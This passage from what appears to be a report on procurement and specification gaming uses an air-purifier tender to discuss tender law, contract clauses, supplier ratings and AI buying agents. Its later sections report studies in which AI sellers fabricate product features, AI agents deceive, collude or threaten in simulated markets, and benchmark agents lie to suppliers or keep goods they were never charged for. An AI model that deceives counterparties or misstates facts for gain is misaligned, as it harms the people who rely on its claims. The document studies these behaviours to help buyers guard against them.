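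The Act also gives a careful buyer two stronger tools. First, an authority may disregard a tender that breaches a procedural requirement, including a requirement to provide information. If the school authority had asked for a noise reading at every fan setting, it could have rejected A's one-line offer for leaving them out. Second, a supplier acts improperly if it fails to provide information the authority has requested, or if its information is incomplete or misleading. The authority must exclude the supplier if this gives the supplier an unfair advantage that only exclusion can remove, but it must hear the supplier first. A supplier that ignores the binding question about noise therefore risks rejection or exclusion.

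US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) summarises Part 15 of the FAR as requiring agencies to evaluate offers by the criteria in the solicitation, document their conclusions, and keep records that can support the award if a losing bidder protests. An agency that relies on an unstated criterion risks losing such a protest. But the Government Accountability Office, which decides many of these protests, lets evaluators consider matters that a stated criterion reasonably covers, even if the solicitation doesn't spell them out. For example, an agency buying purifiers could argue that a noise limit reasonably covers noise at the required cleaning rate.

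US rules have also long dealt with skewed item prices, which they call unbalanced pricing. Before the current overhaul of the FAR, a contracting officer could reject an offer if its unbalanced prices posed an unacceptable risk to the government. This would have given a federal agency grounds to reject Supplier Y's offer of €10 per installation and €120 per repair visit, even though the solicitation limited neither price.

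The overhaul makes it harder to be sure what the current rules are. The FAR Council's *FAR Companion* (2025) describes a plan to remove well over 1,000 mandates and leave more to buyers' "business judgment". Wakeman's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026) reports that the first proposed rules appeared in June 2026 and covered four of the twelve parts the FAR Council had split the work into. In the meantime, agencies have been buying under temporary departures from the old text, so a federal agency's buying agent should check which version applies to each solicitation.

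Canadian courts reach a similar result through contract law. Since a 1981 Supreme Court decision, a compliant bid has created a contract between the buyer and that bidder, known as Contract A, which obliges the buyer to treat bidders fairly and equally. Contract B is the later contract for the work itself. (These letters don't refer to the purifier offers.) Successful lawsuits typically come from lowest bidders whom the buyer excluded for a reason the tender documents didn't clearly state, such as a preference for local firms.

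### More room in the proposed EU rules

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the EU's three procurement directives. The Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* describes rules that would give authorities more freedom to negotiate and put more emphasis on quality. The freedom to negotiate could help an authority that discovers a gap in its requirements after the offers arrive, because it could raise the problem with all the suppliers instead of cancelling the procurement.

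That freedom may depend on planning. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) analyses a draft that leaked in July, two months before the official proposal. Under the draft, an authority would have to announce in advance whether it intended to negotiate. Quality would count for at least 30% of the evaluation, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts. To award on price alone, an authority would have to show that its technical specifications or contract conditions were enough to secure quality. The school authority could have shown this for its finished requirement, and trying to show it for the original one might have exposed the gap.

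Clifford Chance expected Parliament and Council to change the draft considerably and the new rules to apply in 2029 at the earliest. Until then, the 2014 directive remains in force.

### Private buyers are freer

A private school could apply the 38% threshold directly. In most countries, a private buyer that hasn't promised to follow a set procedure can reject an offer because it looks too good to be true, negotiate with one supplier, or change its mind about what it wants. It still has to obey general laws, such as those against discrimination and cartels, and keep any promises it has made to bidders. In Canada, a company that invites formal tenders can also be bound by Contract A.

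A private buyer may still choose to give reasons. A supplier that loses for no apparent reason may not bid again. Other suppliers that expect the same treatment may raise their prices to cover the risk, as bidders for Polish highway contracts did.

### What discretion does in practice

More discretion would let an official reject A because it doesn't serve the purpose of the purchase. It would also let an official who favours C reject B, on the pretext that B's 44 dB leaves too little margin below the limit. Both officials would cite the purpose of the purchase, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two decisions apart.

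Research from Italy is fairly reassuring about giving buyers discretion. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018) compared public works contracts just above and below a value that determined how freely buyers could choose whom to invite to bid. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the observed outcomes didn't get worse and may have improved. Repeat wins may reflect favoritism, but they may also occur because buyers return to firms that did good work.

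Evidence from Hungary is less favourable. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Szucs studied a reform that let authorities avoid open auctions for contracts below a certain value. Authorities set many contract values just under the limit. After correcting for this, Szucs found that discretion raised prices and led authorities to choose less productive contractors.

The two studies are compatible, since discretion can help where officials mostly want good suppliers and do harm where they want to reward friends. Both concern the freedom to choose who competes or how, whereas the school authority would need the freedom to reject a compliant offer. The freedom to reject is easier to abuse because the official uses it after seeing the prices.

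An official can still show favouritism when an AI agent checks the offers, by choosing the agent's instructions and deciding which of its answers to keep. Suppose an agent wrongly flags a good offer 10% of the time, and each run is independent. An official who wants to reject that offer and runs the check ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one flag, with a well-written justification. The authority can prevent this by setting the number of runs in advance and saving all of them.

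### Official rules on AI in bid evaluation

In late October 2026, industry and legal experts called on the FAR Council to set standards for AI in federal procurement. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids. The General Services Administration had issued an AI policy at the start of that month (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but it concerns AI that the government buys, not AI used to evaluate bids.

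Two memoranda from the White House budget office already require agencies to identify their uses of generative AI and decide which are "high-impact", according to Timm's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026). A use is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Using an agent whose flag leads an official to reject an offer could easily meet this definition. Timm, an attorney, writes that watchdog reports show agencies neglecting these duties.

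Individual agencies have begun to set their own terms for using AI in evaluation. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a notice in which US Special Operations Command told bidders that it might use AI to summarise proposals, check compliance and highlight strengths, weaknesses and risks. The command reserved all final judgments for government personnel.

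Such a promise may mean little if the officials see only the AI's account of the offers. An article in the National Law Review warns that generative AI can omit critical details and blur distinctions between proposals. In the purifier tender, a summary reading "all four offers meet both limits" would hide the only difference that matters. Tillipman, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, expects tools that rate proposals and draft complete evaluations, and notes that they can influence an award even if the agency calls them advisory.

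The procurement law scholar Sánchez-Graells (2021) criticised the original proposal for the EU's AI Act because it left the use of AI in procurement to voluntary codes of conduct. An EU authority's ordinary duties of equal treatment, verification and giving reasons still apply when it uses an agent.

### What an agent may decide alone

Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. AI is clearly useful for formal checks, such as whether a form is present or a deadline was met, because these mostly follow fixed rules. Compliance questions that require interpretation are harder to reduce to rules, and most suspect offers raise questions of this kind.

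For a public purchase, a reasonable division would be:

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Ask all remaining suppliers the same question about a published requirement | Agent |
| Mark a constraint as unknown and request the missing evidence | Agent |
| Order a test | Agent, within a budget and under a rule set in advance |
| Accept a supplier's answer as a binding condition | Named person |
| Reject an offer or exclude a supplier | Named person, after hearing the supplier |
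| Cancel and reissue | Named person other than the official who ran the tender |
| Award the contract | Named person |

A private buyer can delegate more. Having a person review a decision makes sense if the chance that they would catch a mistake, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of the review. If a review takes €50 of staff time and a mistake could cost €36,000, review is worthwhile when the person would catch more than one such mistake in 720 decisions. The agent can decide alone on a €20 box of pens.

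The named person also has to do more than sign. US federal rules require the official who selects the winner to make and document an independent judgment. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI evaluation will probably succeed because an agency failed to document its decision. The official should therefore read the relevant part of the offer itself and write down the reason for the decision before looking at any justification the agent drafted.

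Losing bidders may get to read that reason. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes a rule, proposed in June 2026, that would entitle some bidders who protest directly to a US agency to a redacted copy of the document explaining the award. A record that can survive such a reading should contain:

- the requirement as published, with any corrections and their dates
- each offer and the evidence behind it, in the form the agent received them
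- the agent's model, version and instructions, and the output of every run, including those the authority didn't use
- every question to a supplier, the answer, and any test report
- the official's name and reason, tied to a published requirement
- how the authority treated other offers with the same problem

For Offer A under the finished requirement, the official could write:

> Offer A does not meet the published requirement to clean at least 300 m³/h at no more than 45 dB at a single fan setting. The laboratory measured 320 m³/h at 62 dB and 90 m³/h at 44 dB, and no setting met both limits. The supplier saw the report and did not dispute it. Offer B passed the same test.

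The statement "The agent found an 88% probability that Offer A is gaming the specification" would be inadequate because it doesn't identify a requirement that Offer A failed.

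## Contract terms, acceptance and the supplier's record

Some gaps will go undetected in every check before award. Once the authority has signed, it can no longer reject the offer, so its protection depends on what the supplier has promised and on how much money or future business the supplier can still lose.

### When the law supplies the purpose

Sales law sometimes adds a promise that the buyer never wrote down. Section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has enacted, covers goods bought for a particular purpose. Under the District of Columbia's version (D.C. Code, 1963), the seller implicitly promises that the goods will suit that purpose if it has reason to know the purpose and that the buyer is relying on its skill or judgment. The official comment gives the example of shoes, which people generally buy to walk on ordinary ground, although a seller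 may know that one customer wants a pair for climbing mountains.

Section 14 of the UK's *Sale of Goods Act 1979* requires goods sold by a business to be reasonably fit for any purpose the buyer has stated or implied to the seller. This doesn't apply if the buyer doesn't rely on the seller's skill or judgment, or if it would be unreasonable to do so.

A's supplier knew that its machines were going into classrooms, so both rules seem to favour the school authority. The difficulty is showing that the authority relied on the supplier's judgment. The supplier can answer that the authority never asked it to recommend a purifier, but wrote its own figures and took the cheapest machine that met them. The US comment generally gives fitness for purpose priority over conflicting warranties, but not where the buyer took on the job of supplying the technical specifications. So the detailed requirement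 that lets an agent compare offers also weakens the buyer's claim that it trusted the supplier to choose.

The protection can fail in other ways:

- A buyer that insists on a particular brand isn't relying on the seller's judgment.
- Under the US code, a seller can exclude the promise in conspicuous writing, so an agent should look for such a line in the standard terms attached to an offer.
- An order may not mention a purpose at all. A payment mandate that lists item numbers and a budget tells the seller nothing about lessons or teachers.

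Both countries also have a more general rule about quality, but it helps the buyer less. The US version, which Open Casebook reproduces, requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes, and A's machine might be good enough in a bedroom. The UK Act requires "satisfactory quality" and takes the price into account, which favours the seller of a €180 machine. The Act also doesn't cover defects that the buyer's examination before the contract should have revealed, so a buyer who tests carelessly can be worse off than one who doesn't test at all.

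The authority can avoid most of these arguments by telling each supplier what the machines are for and that it is relying on the supplier to judge whether they are suitable, and by keeping the replies.

### Liable for following the standard

A buyer is safer if the contract promises the result. In 2006, the energy company E.ON invited tenders for the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. The foundations later failed, and the UK Supreme Court decided who should pay in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (Lord Neuberger, 2017).

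The contractor, MT Højgaard, had to follow J101, a design standard from the certification agency Det Norske Veritas (DNV). Each foundation had a steel pile more than four metres across, with a 120-tonne steel section fitted to the top and grout holding the two together. J101 included an equation for how well the grout would grip the steel. One value in the equation was wrong by a factor of about ten, which made the joint look much stronger than it was. MT Højgaard used the value and concluded that it could leave out shear keys, ridges that help stop the parts sliding. DNV reviewed and approved the design.

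MT Højgaard finished the work in February 2009. In April 2010, the upper sections began to slip down the piles. The two companies agreed that repairs would cost €26.25 million and asked the courts which of them should pay.

The trial judge found that MT Højgaard had not been negligent but had still broken the contract. A paragraph in the technical requirements said the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement". The Court of Appeal thought this was "too slender a thread" to support such a heavy obligation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and MT Højgaard had to bear the cost.

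Neuberger drew on cases going back to 1876. In one, Scottish shipbuilders promised a ship that could carry 1,800 tons and built it to a model the customer approved. A ship built to that model could not carry that much, and the builders still had to pay damages. Neuberger concluded that courts in the UK and Canada generally hold a contractor to the result it promised, even if the customer specified the design. E.ON's documents supported this conclusion by describing their requirements as minimums and making the contractor responsible for finding where the design needed more, but he would have reached it without those words.

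The case is useful to a buyer because MT Højgaard wasn't gaming anything, and E.ON did not have to prove bad intent or even carelessness. A school authority with a similar promise therefore wouldn't have to show that A's supplier had noticed the gap. But the promise has to be in the contract. E.ON's contract defined "fit for purpose" by reference to its written requirements, and the authority's original line, "at least 300 m³/h; at most 45 dB", doesn't mention a purpose.

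E.ON was also lucky that the defects appeared in time, because its contract barred nearly all claims for those that appeared more than 24 months after it took over the works. Neuberger leaned towards reading the paragraph as a promise that the foundations were designed to last 20 years. On that reading, E.ON would have 24 months to discover that they weren't. A buyer whose contract promises a long life but allows only a short period for claims should therefore look for early signs of wear instead of waiting for a breakdown.

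Suppliers resist promising that what they deliver will be fit for its purpose. Building's *A fitness for purpose obligation has been ratified by the highest court* reports that contract negotiators often advise against such promises because the supplier's insurance may not pay out. If the supplier can't pay either, the buyer recovers no money, even with a good legal claim.

### A purpose clause for the purifiers

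The authority could add this to the finished requirement:

> The authority is buying these purifiers to keep classroom air clean during lessons, quietly enough for pupils to hear the teacher. It relies on the supplier to judge whether its machine can do this. The figures in the requirement are minimums, and a machine that meets them but does not serve this purpose in an ordinary classroom does not meet the contract. The authority will pay 80% of the price when a random sample of the delivered machines passes the test in the requirement, and the other 20% after one school year if a second sample passes. The authority's approval of a design, a test or a delivery does not release the supplier from these obligations. If a machine fails within three years, the supplier will repair or replace it within ten school days, or refund the full price.

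The clause should hold the supplier only to what a purifier can do. "Fewer pupils off sick" is closer to what the authority ultimately wants, but it depends on much more than the machine. A supplier would refuse to promise it or charge heavily for doing so. "Ordinary classroom" also needs limits, such as the 150 to 250 cubic metres in the test conditions.

Suppose suppliers add €5 to the price of each machine for making the promise, or €1,000 in all. If an undiscovered gap would make B's machines useless and the promise would let the buyer recover the full €58,000, the promise would be worth having whenever the chance of such a gap was above 1.7%.

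### Acceptance and money held back

Acceptance usually makes it harder to return goods. Under English law, a buyer that keeps goods for more than a reasonable time without objecting loses the right to reject them, though it can still claim damages. The Uniform Commercial Code lets a buyer revoke its acceptance if a serious defect was difficult to discover.

The clause has a second test after a year because a test on delivery will catch a machine that is too loud but not a filter that clogs by half-term. An agent that releases the full payment as soon as the delivery papers match the order gives up the authority's leverage before anyone can know how long a filter lasts. The last sentence of the clause's second paragraph keeps the supplier liable even if the agent overlooks a defect, just as E.ON's contract kept the contractor liable even if E.ON's engineer failed to spot one.

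The amount the authority should hold back depends on the supplier's profit and the chance that the machine is properly tested. A's supplier spends €150 on a machine it sells for €180. Suppose the authority could recover only the money it holds back, because going to court would take years. If it held back 10%, or €18, the supplier would still make €12 on a useless machine. To remove the profit, the authority has to hold back more than €30, or 17% of the price, and be certain to run the test. If it ran the test only half the time, it would have to hold back more than €60, or 33%. The 20% in the clause is enough only if the chance of a proper test is above 83%.

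Withholding payment also costs honest suppliers money. On B's contract, the authority would hold back €11,600 for a year. At 6% interest, that would cost the supplier about €700, or €3.50 a machine. The authority might also invent a reason not to pay, so an independent laboratory should decide whether the second sample passes.

### What a warranty reveals

Sanford Grossman explained in a 1981 paper why suppliers with good laboratory results publish them, and he made a related argument there about warranties. A promise to pay for failures costs a seller little if the product rarely fails, so a seller's willingness to make that promise is better evidence of reliability than a claim without a warranty.

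Suppose 5% of good purifiers and 60% of bad ones would stop meeting the limits within three years. A full refund of €290 would then cost a good supplier an average of €14.50 per machine and a bad one €174. The good supplier can add this average cost to its price, but the bad one can't match the offer.

This works only if someone can show that the machine has failed and that the school didn't cause the failure, and if the supplier still exists when the claim arrives. The wording also matters, because ordinary warranties cover defects in materials and workmanship, and A's machine has none. Every unit works as designed, so A's supplier could offer a ten-year warranty of that kind at little cost. An agent that gives points for the length of a warranty would then rank A first.

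### Repairing the contract later

A buyer that leaves something out of a contract can usually add it after signing, but the change costs extra. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) studied highway paving, where plans often change after work begins. They estimated that adaptation costs, the costs of disruption and renegotiation when a contract changes, came to between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid. Contractors expect these costs and allow for them when they bid. Markups due to market power or firms' private information about their costs were much smaller.

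On B's contract, 7.5% to 14% would be €4,350 to €8,120. The real figure would probably be lower, because purifiers come finished from a factory, while a road crew can discover bad ground halfway through a job. Still, disputes use up this money, whereas the hold-up payment in Tirole's model goes to the supplier.

That is a reason to settle terms early, but no contract can settle everything. Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested one consequence in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Buyers and sellers agreed on a contract before they knew what the product would cost the seller. A rigid contract fixed the price, and if the cost turned out too high, they couldn't trade. A flexible contract set a price range, and the buyer picked a price from it once the cost was known. The seller then chose between normal quality and low quality, which hurt the buyer without saving the seller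 anything.

Sellers delivered low quality much more often under flexible contracts than under rigid ones, and many pairs traded under rigid contracts even though these sometimes prevented a sale. If sellers were purely selfish, they would never choose low quality here, and the flexible contract should be better. The sellers' behavior instead fits Hart and Moore's account of shading, because a fixed price gives a seller less to resent.

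For the purifiers, this suggests fixing the price and the consequences of failure in advance. A clause that let the authority cut the final payment "if performance disappoints" would give a supplier much more to resent than one that tied the cut to a measurement. But also fixing the make of the fan might stop the supplier from replacing a discontinued fan with a better one. Nobody can write down everything a good supplier does, such as providing a technician who is helpful on the phone. The participants were trading an abstract product in a laboratory, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large these effects would be for a manufacturer.

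### Scoring what suppliers did last time

A supplier that wants more work has a reason to do things the contract can't enforce. Acea, the Italian utility whose suppliers went from 25% to 90% compliance, provides electricity and water in and around Rome. In October 2007, after several fatal accidents, it began using a new inspection system for work on its electricity grid. Decarolis and colleagues describe the system in the 2023 version of their study.

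Inspectors checked up to 136 items, from materials to site safety, and marked each as a pass, a fail or impossible to inspect. An average visit covered 34 of them. To prevent favouritism, Acea drew the sites at random every week and picked three-person teams at random from about 12 engineers. A supplier's record was its weighted pass rate over the previous 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner of an auction was to be the bidder with the highest score:

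score = 0.75 × (1 − price / reserve price) + 0.25 × record

A firm with a record of 0.9 gets 0.15 more points for it than a firm with a record of 0.3. To make up the difference, the second firm has to cut its price by an extra 20% of the reserve price (0.15 / 0.75). This was a very large advantage, since the average winning discount before the reform was about 22%.

Acea collected data for two months before telling suppliers what it was for. It announced the plan in December 2007 and explained it at four more meetings over the next 13 months. Compliance passed 80% before the first scored auction, in mid-2010, and then settled at about 90%. It stayed there until the data end in 2017, although Acea dropped the scoring after a year because suppliers complained and there were doubts about its legality. Inspections continued, and inspectors could suspend work if they found major problems.

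The contracts had always included penalties, but Acea never enforced them because the Italian courts were too slow. The threat of losing future work was more credible.

The suppliers knew what Acea was measuring, and they improved most on the items with the most weight. There is good evidence that the work itself got better, although that pattern could be a sign of gaming. Blackouts weren't part of the score, yet they became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities. Acea's water service, which the reform didn't cover, showed no such improvement.

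The effect on prices is less clear. Discounts grew at first, as firms competed for contracts that would earn them a record, and shrank once they had one. From before the announcement to after it, the average winning discount fell from 21.7% to 19.0% at Acea and rose from 21.3% to 23.0% at other utilities, a relative fall of 4.4 percentage points at Acea. But Decarolis and colleagues found no significant overall change in the 2016 version of their study, and concluded in the later version that the improvement came at virtually no cost to the buyer. The later version's model suggests that suppliers bore much of the cost, with the winner's profit falling by about 12% under scored auctions. Even a modest price rise would have been good value, since Decarolis and colleagues put the safety benefits alone at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year.

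The legal doubts arose because scoring criteria are supposed to concern the bid, not the bidder. Todesco notes in *The Importance of Reputation in Public Contract Bids* that the EU's 2014 directive lets buyers use past performance to limit who may bid, which may be safer for a public authority. The school authority's bigger problem is that it rarely buys purifiers, so a supplier would care about its inspection records only if the authority shared them with other schools.

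### Ratings for AI sellers

Online marketplaces can't send engineers to every seller, so they rely on complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether complaints can discipline AI sellers. They had four language models write product listings from real catalogues. Each model saw only some of a product's true features and could add others. The researchers counted an added feature as a fabrication if the product didn't have it.

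Although the sellers had instructions to list only genuine features, between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were fabricated, depending on the model. These percentages cover only the added features, not the whole listing. Five other ways of asking for honesty did little better for most models. A warning that false claims would bring complaints and penalties cut the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the rate stayed above 70% for the two open models.

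The sellers were under strong pressure. In one version, their only stated objective was to beat competitors, and another added "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to cover the honesty instruction. The models were also old by late 2026. As in the market for data tools, the supplier's instructions to its agent probably matter as much as the agent's own restraint.

Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty that needs no knowledge of the truth. Let *H* be the harm a seller does, which can be read as the share of its buyers who are misled. If a share *m* of misled buyers complain, and a share *s* of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the complaint rate is on average:

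*D* = *mH* + *s*(1 − *H*)

The marketplace sees only *D*. It lowers the seller's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 to 1, by:

*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The "deadband" τ is the complaint rate that the marketplace leaves unpenalized, because honest sellers get some complaints too. In the experiments, *s* was 5% and τ was 7.5%. The parameter λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a good reputation, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers question trusted sellers less. With their value of 3.6, a top-rated seller's penalty is 4.6 times that of a bottom-rated seller with the same excess of complaints.

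In the simulated market, honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, but only 91% under a flat penalty without a deadband. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers, but the penalty alone barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. They fabricated less only when the researchers also responded to a drop in reputation by sending them a note telling them to reverse their last change. A version of the note that kept reminding them reduced fabrication by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A marketplace could send such notes to its sellers, but a supplier that runs its own agent could filter them out.

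The rule depends on honest sellers being common enough for the marketplace to work out the normal rate of complaints. The marketplace also has to guess how much less often buyers complain about trusted sellers, since it can't observe this. Most importantly, misled buyers must complain noticeably more than satisfied ones.

### When nobody notices the loss

Offer A fails that last condition, because nobody in the classroom can see that the air is dirty. A teacher might complain about the noise at top speed, but the supplier would reply that the low setting makes 44 dB, as promised. The table applies the formula to this case. The 5% and 7.5% come from the experiments, and the other figures are invented.

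| Seller | Buyers misled | Misled buyers who complain | Complaint rate | Excess over 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | – | 5% | None |
| Sells machines that often break down | 50% | 60% | 32.5% | 25 points |
| Offer A | 100% | 5% | 5% | None |
| Offer A, with measurements in one room in ten | 100% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 7 points |

A's supplier misleads every buyer and has the same complaint rate as an honest seller. Its reputation would rise over time, because the rule lets reputations recover when there is no penalty. No choice of *c* or λ helps, because both are multiplied by zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails when complaints from misled buyers become indistinguishable from noise, and say the remedy is a better signal.

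The authority can get a better signal by taking measurements. In the last row, it measures the air in a random tenth of the classrooms and files a complaint for each failure. This triggers the penalty but wastes most of the information. Every measured machine has failed, but averaging those results with the lack of complaints from the other rooms makes the problem look minor. It would be better to publish the measurements separately from the complaints. An agent should also read the complaints, not just count them, because ten teachers who write "too loud on the high setting" are describing the gap in the requirement, even if they don't know it.

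### Deposits that buyers can claim

A seller can also back its claim with money. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers could offer good or bad products and describe either as good. In one version, buyers had only ratings to rely on. In the other, sellers could also attach a "warrant", a deposit they would lose if a buyer successfully challenged the description.

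The seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a bad one as good. A successful challenge cost the seller an $8 deposit, turning the $6 profit into a $2 loss. If *p* is the chance of a challenge, deception earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than $4 when *p* is above one in four. A challenge cost the buyer $1.

The table shows the average number of deceptive sales per run. In the last three rows, the sellers could talk to each other and received a message describing financial pressure.

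| Condition | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher marketplace fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Without added pressure, warrants cut deception from 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers ended up better off. They made little difference in the price war. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely. Another set of runs with ratings alone had about 132 deceptive listings per run, almost three times as many as in the first row.

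The comparison also puts ratings at a disadvantage. Buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on offer, so every product sold and a bad rating didn't hurt the seller. Ratings would probably work better where buyers can be selective. Buyers also always learned a product's true quality after buying it, which doesn't happen with Offer A.

A warrant on A's original claim, "320 m³/h, 44 dB", would be useless because the claim is true, so a school that challenged it would lose its fee. The supplier has to back a claim that matches the purpose with its deposit, such as "at least 300 m³/h at no more than 45 dB, at one fan setting". Any school with the right instruments could then challenge that claim and win the deposit, and a marketplace could let testing firms bring challenges for a share of the deposit.

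### Sellers that start again under a new name

Penalties that work through reputation are weaker when suppliers can easily replace a bad reputation with a new one. When Lei and colleagues let sellers wipe their ratings and re-enter the market, sellers did so about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller. Sellers may also stop caring about their reputation when they don't expect to trade again. When asked to imagine that it was the last round, every seller said it would switch to low quality. An authority that buys purifiers once a decade faces this problem with nearly every purchase, because its supplier has little reason to expect another sale.

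Acea's rule for newcomers shows how hard it is to stop suppliers from escaping a bad record. To avoid shutting out new firms, Acea gave any firm with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average record of the other bidders. A firm with a record of 0.3 could in principle have re-registered under another name, received a record of 0.9 if that was the average, and eliminated its rivals' advantage of 20% of the reserve price. Acea could have recognised a returning contractor because it dealt with only 73 over ten years. An online marketplace can't count on recognising a returning supplier when an AI agent can open a new account in seconds.

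Giving newcomers a low starting record removes the incentive to change names, but it also keeps out honest new firms. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Carbone and colleagues (*Past performance and entry in procurement*, 2020) found that some ways of scoring past performance discouraged new suppliers, but that well-designed ones need not. A buyer can also attach the record to something harder to change than a name. For purifiers, that could be the factory, the company's owners or the machine model, since A's machine will still clean only 90 m³/h at 44 dB whoever sells it.

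Deposits and retained payments still work when a supplier changes its name, because it has to put up the money again. But the deposit may have to be large. Suppose A's supplier falsely promises 300 m³/h at 45 dB. If nobody finds out, it earns €30 a machine. If someone does, it refunds the price, loses the €150 the machine cost to make and forfeits the deposit. With a 10% chance of discovery, the deposit has to exceed €120 a machine to make lying unprofitable. At 5% it has to exceed €420, or €84,000 for the whole order, which many honest small firms couldn't afford.

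Raising the chance of discovery is much cheaper. The authority can measure one machine at the right fan setting on delivery and reserve the retained payment for faults that take a school year to appear.

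## Judging whether a buying agent is fit for the task

The school authority shouldn't rely on a sales sheet to judge a buying agent, just as it wouldn't rely on one to choose a purifier. Researchers have published many scores for AI agents that buy and sell, but few show whether an agent would notice what is wrong with Offer A.

### What existing evaluations measure

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers online and ordering by email. Its score is its bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate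 that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

An agent's balance is a poor measure of how well it reads offers, because the balance also depends on pricing and stock control. An agent can even raise it by lying. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 79% of the prices it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. The suppliers' tricks aren't specification gaming either, since an overpriced can of cola is still the product the agent ordered, and a supplier that baits and switches breaks its promise.

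Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested purchasing without any sellers. An agent has a budget and a price list, and tries to equip as many workers as possible. It doesn't know how effective each product is, but it can try 100 purchase plans and learns after each one how many workers the plan would support. If *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the total effectiveness it buys in each of *k* categories, that number is:

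(*S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *S*ₖ)<sup>1/*k*</sup>

At the hardest level, with 100 products in ten categories, Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6% of the best possible result over 12 problems. Of eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, it was the best at this task. An agent can stay within the budget, the only written limit, and still make a useless purchase. A plan that leaves out one category supports nobody, because one of the factors in the formula is zero. But the agent puts that plan together itself, and the feedback immediately shows the failure, whereas the school authority gets no such feedback about the air in its classrooms.

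Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and buy, using invented customer and business data. With the models available in October 2025, buying agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that speed gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The study measures economic welfare, manipulation and bias, but has no separate measure for offers that match a request yet are useless to the customer.

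In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied what agents write to each other when they run competing vending machines. They classified 2,583 emails from 20 simulated years, written by 13 models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have newer successors. They judged 12.6% of the emails to be misaligned, meaning the emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims. The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if its counterparty had recently sent one.

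Rival operators sent these emails to each other, so the study doesn't test whether a buyer can recognise an offer that meets the requirements as written but is useless. The study's closest category is manipulation, which includes framing that misleads without being demonstrably false. The AI judges' differences of interpretation were concentrated in this category, which suggests that a test of gamed offers shouldn't rely on a judge to decide which offers are gamed.

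A buyer may also want to know whether an agent understands procurement law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears procurement disputes. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour written judgment on a set of facts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B scored satisfactorily on the questions, but none passed the written part. These models are old, so the result is weak evidence of what agents could do in late 2026. The exam also contains no offers to accept or reject. The result still shows that an agent can know the rules but apply them badly to a case.

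### Newer tests that come closer

*Business Arena* (2026) lets agents choose from 965 offers from 831 suppliers. Some suppliers overstate their quality, and agents have to learn from deliveries which ones to avoid. This setup tests how agents respond to false claims, whereas Offer A's claims are true.

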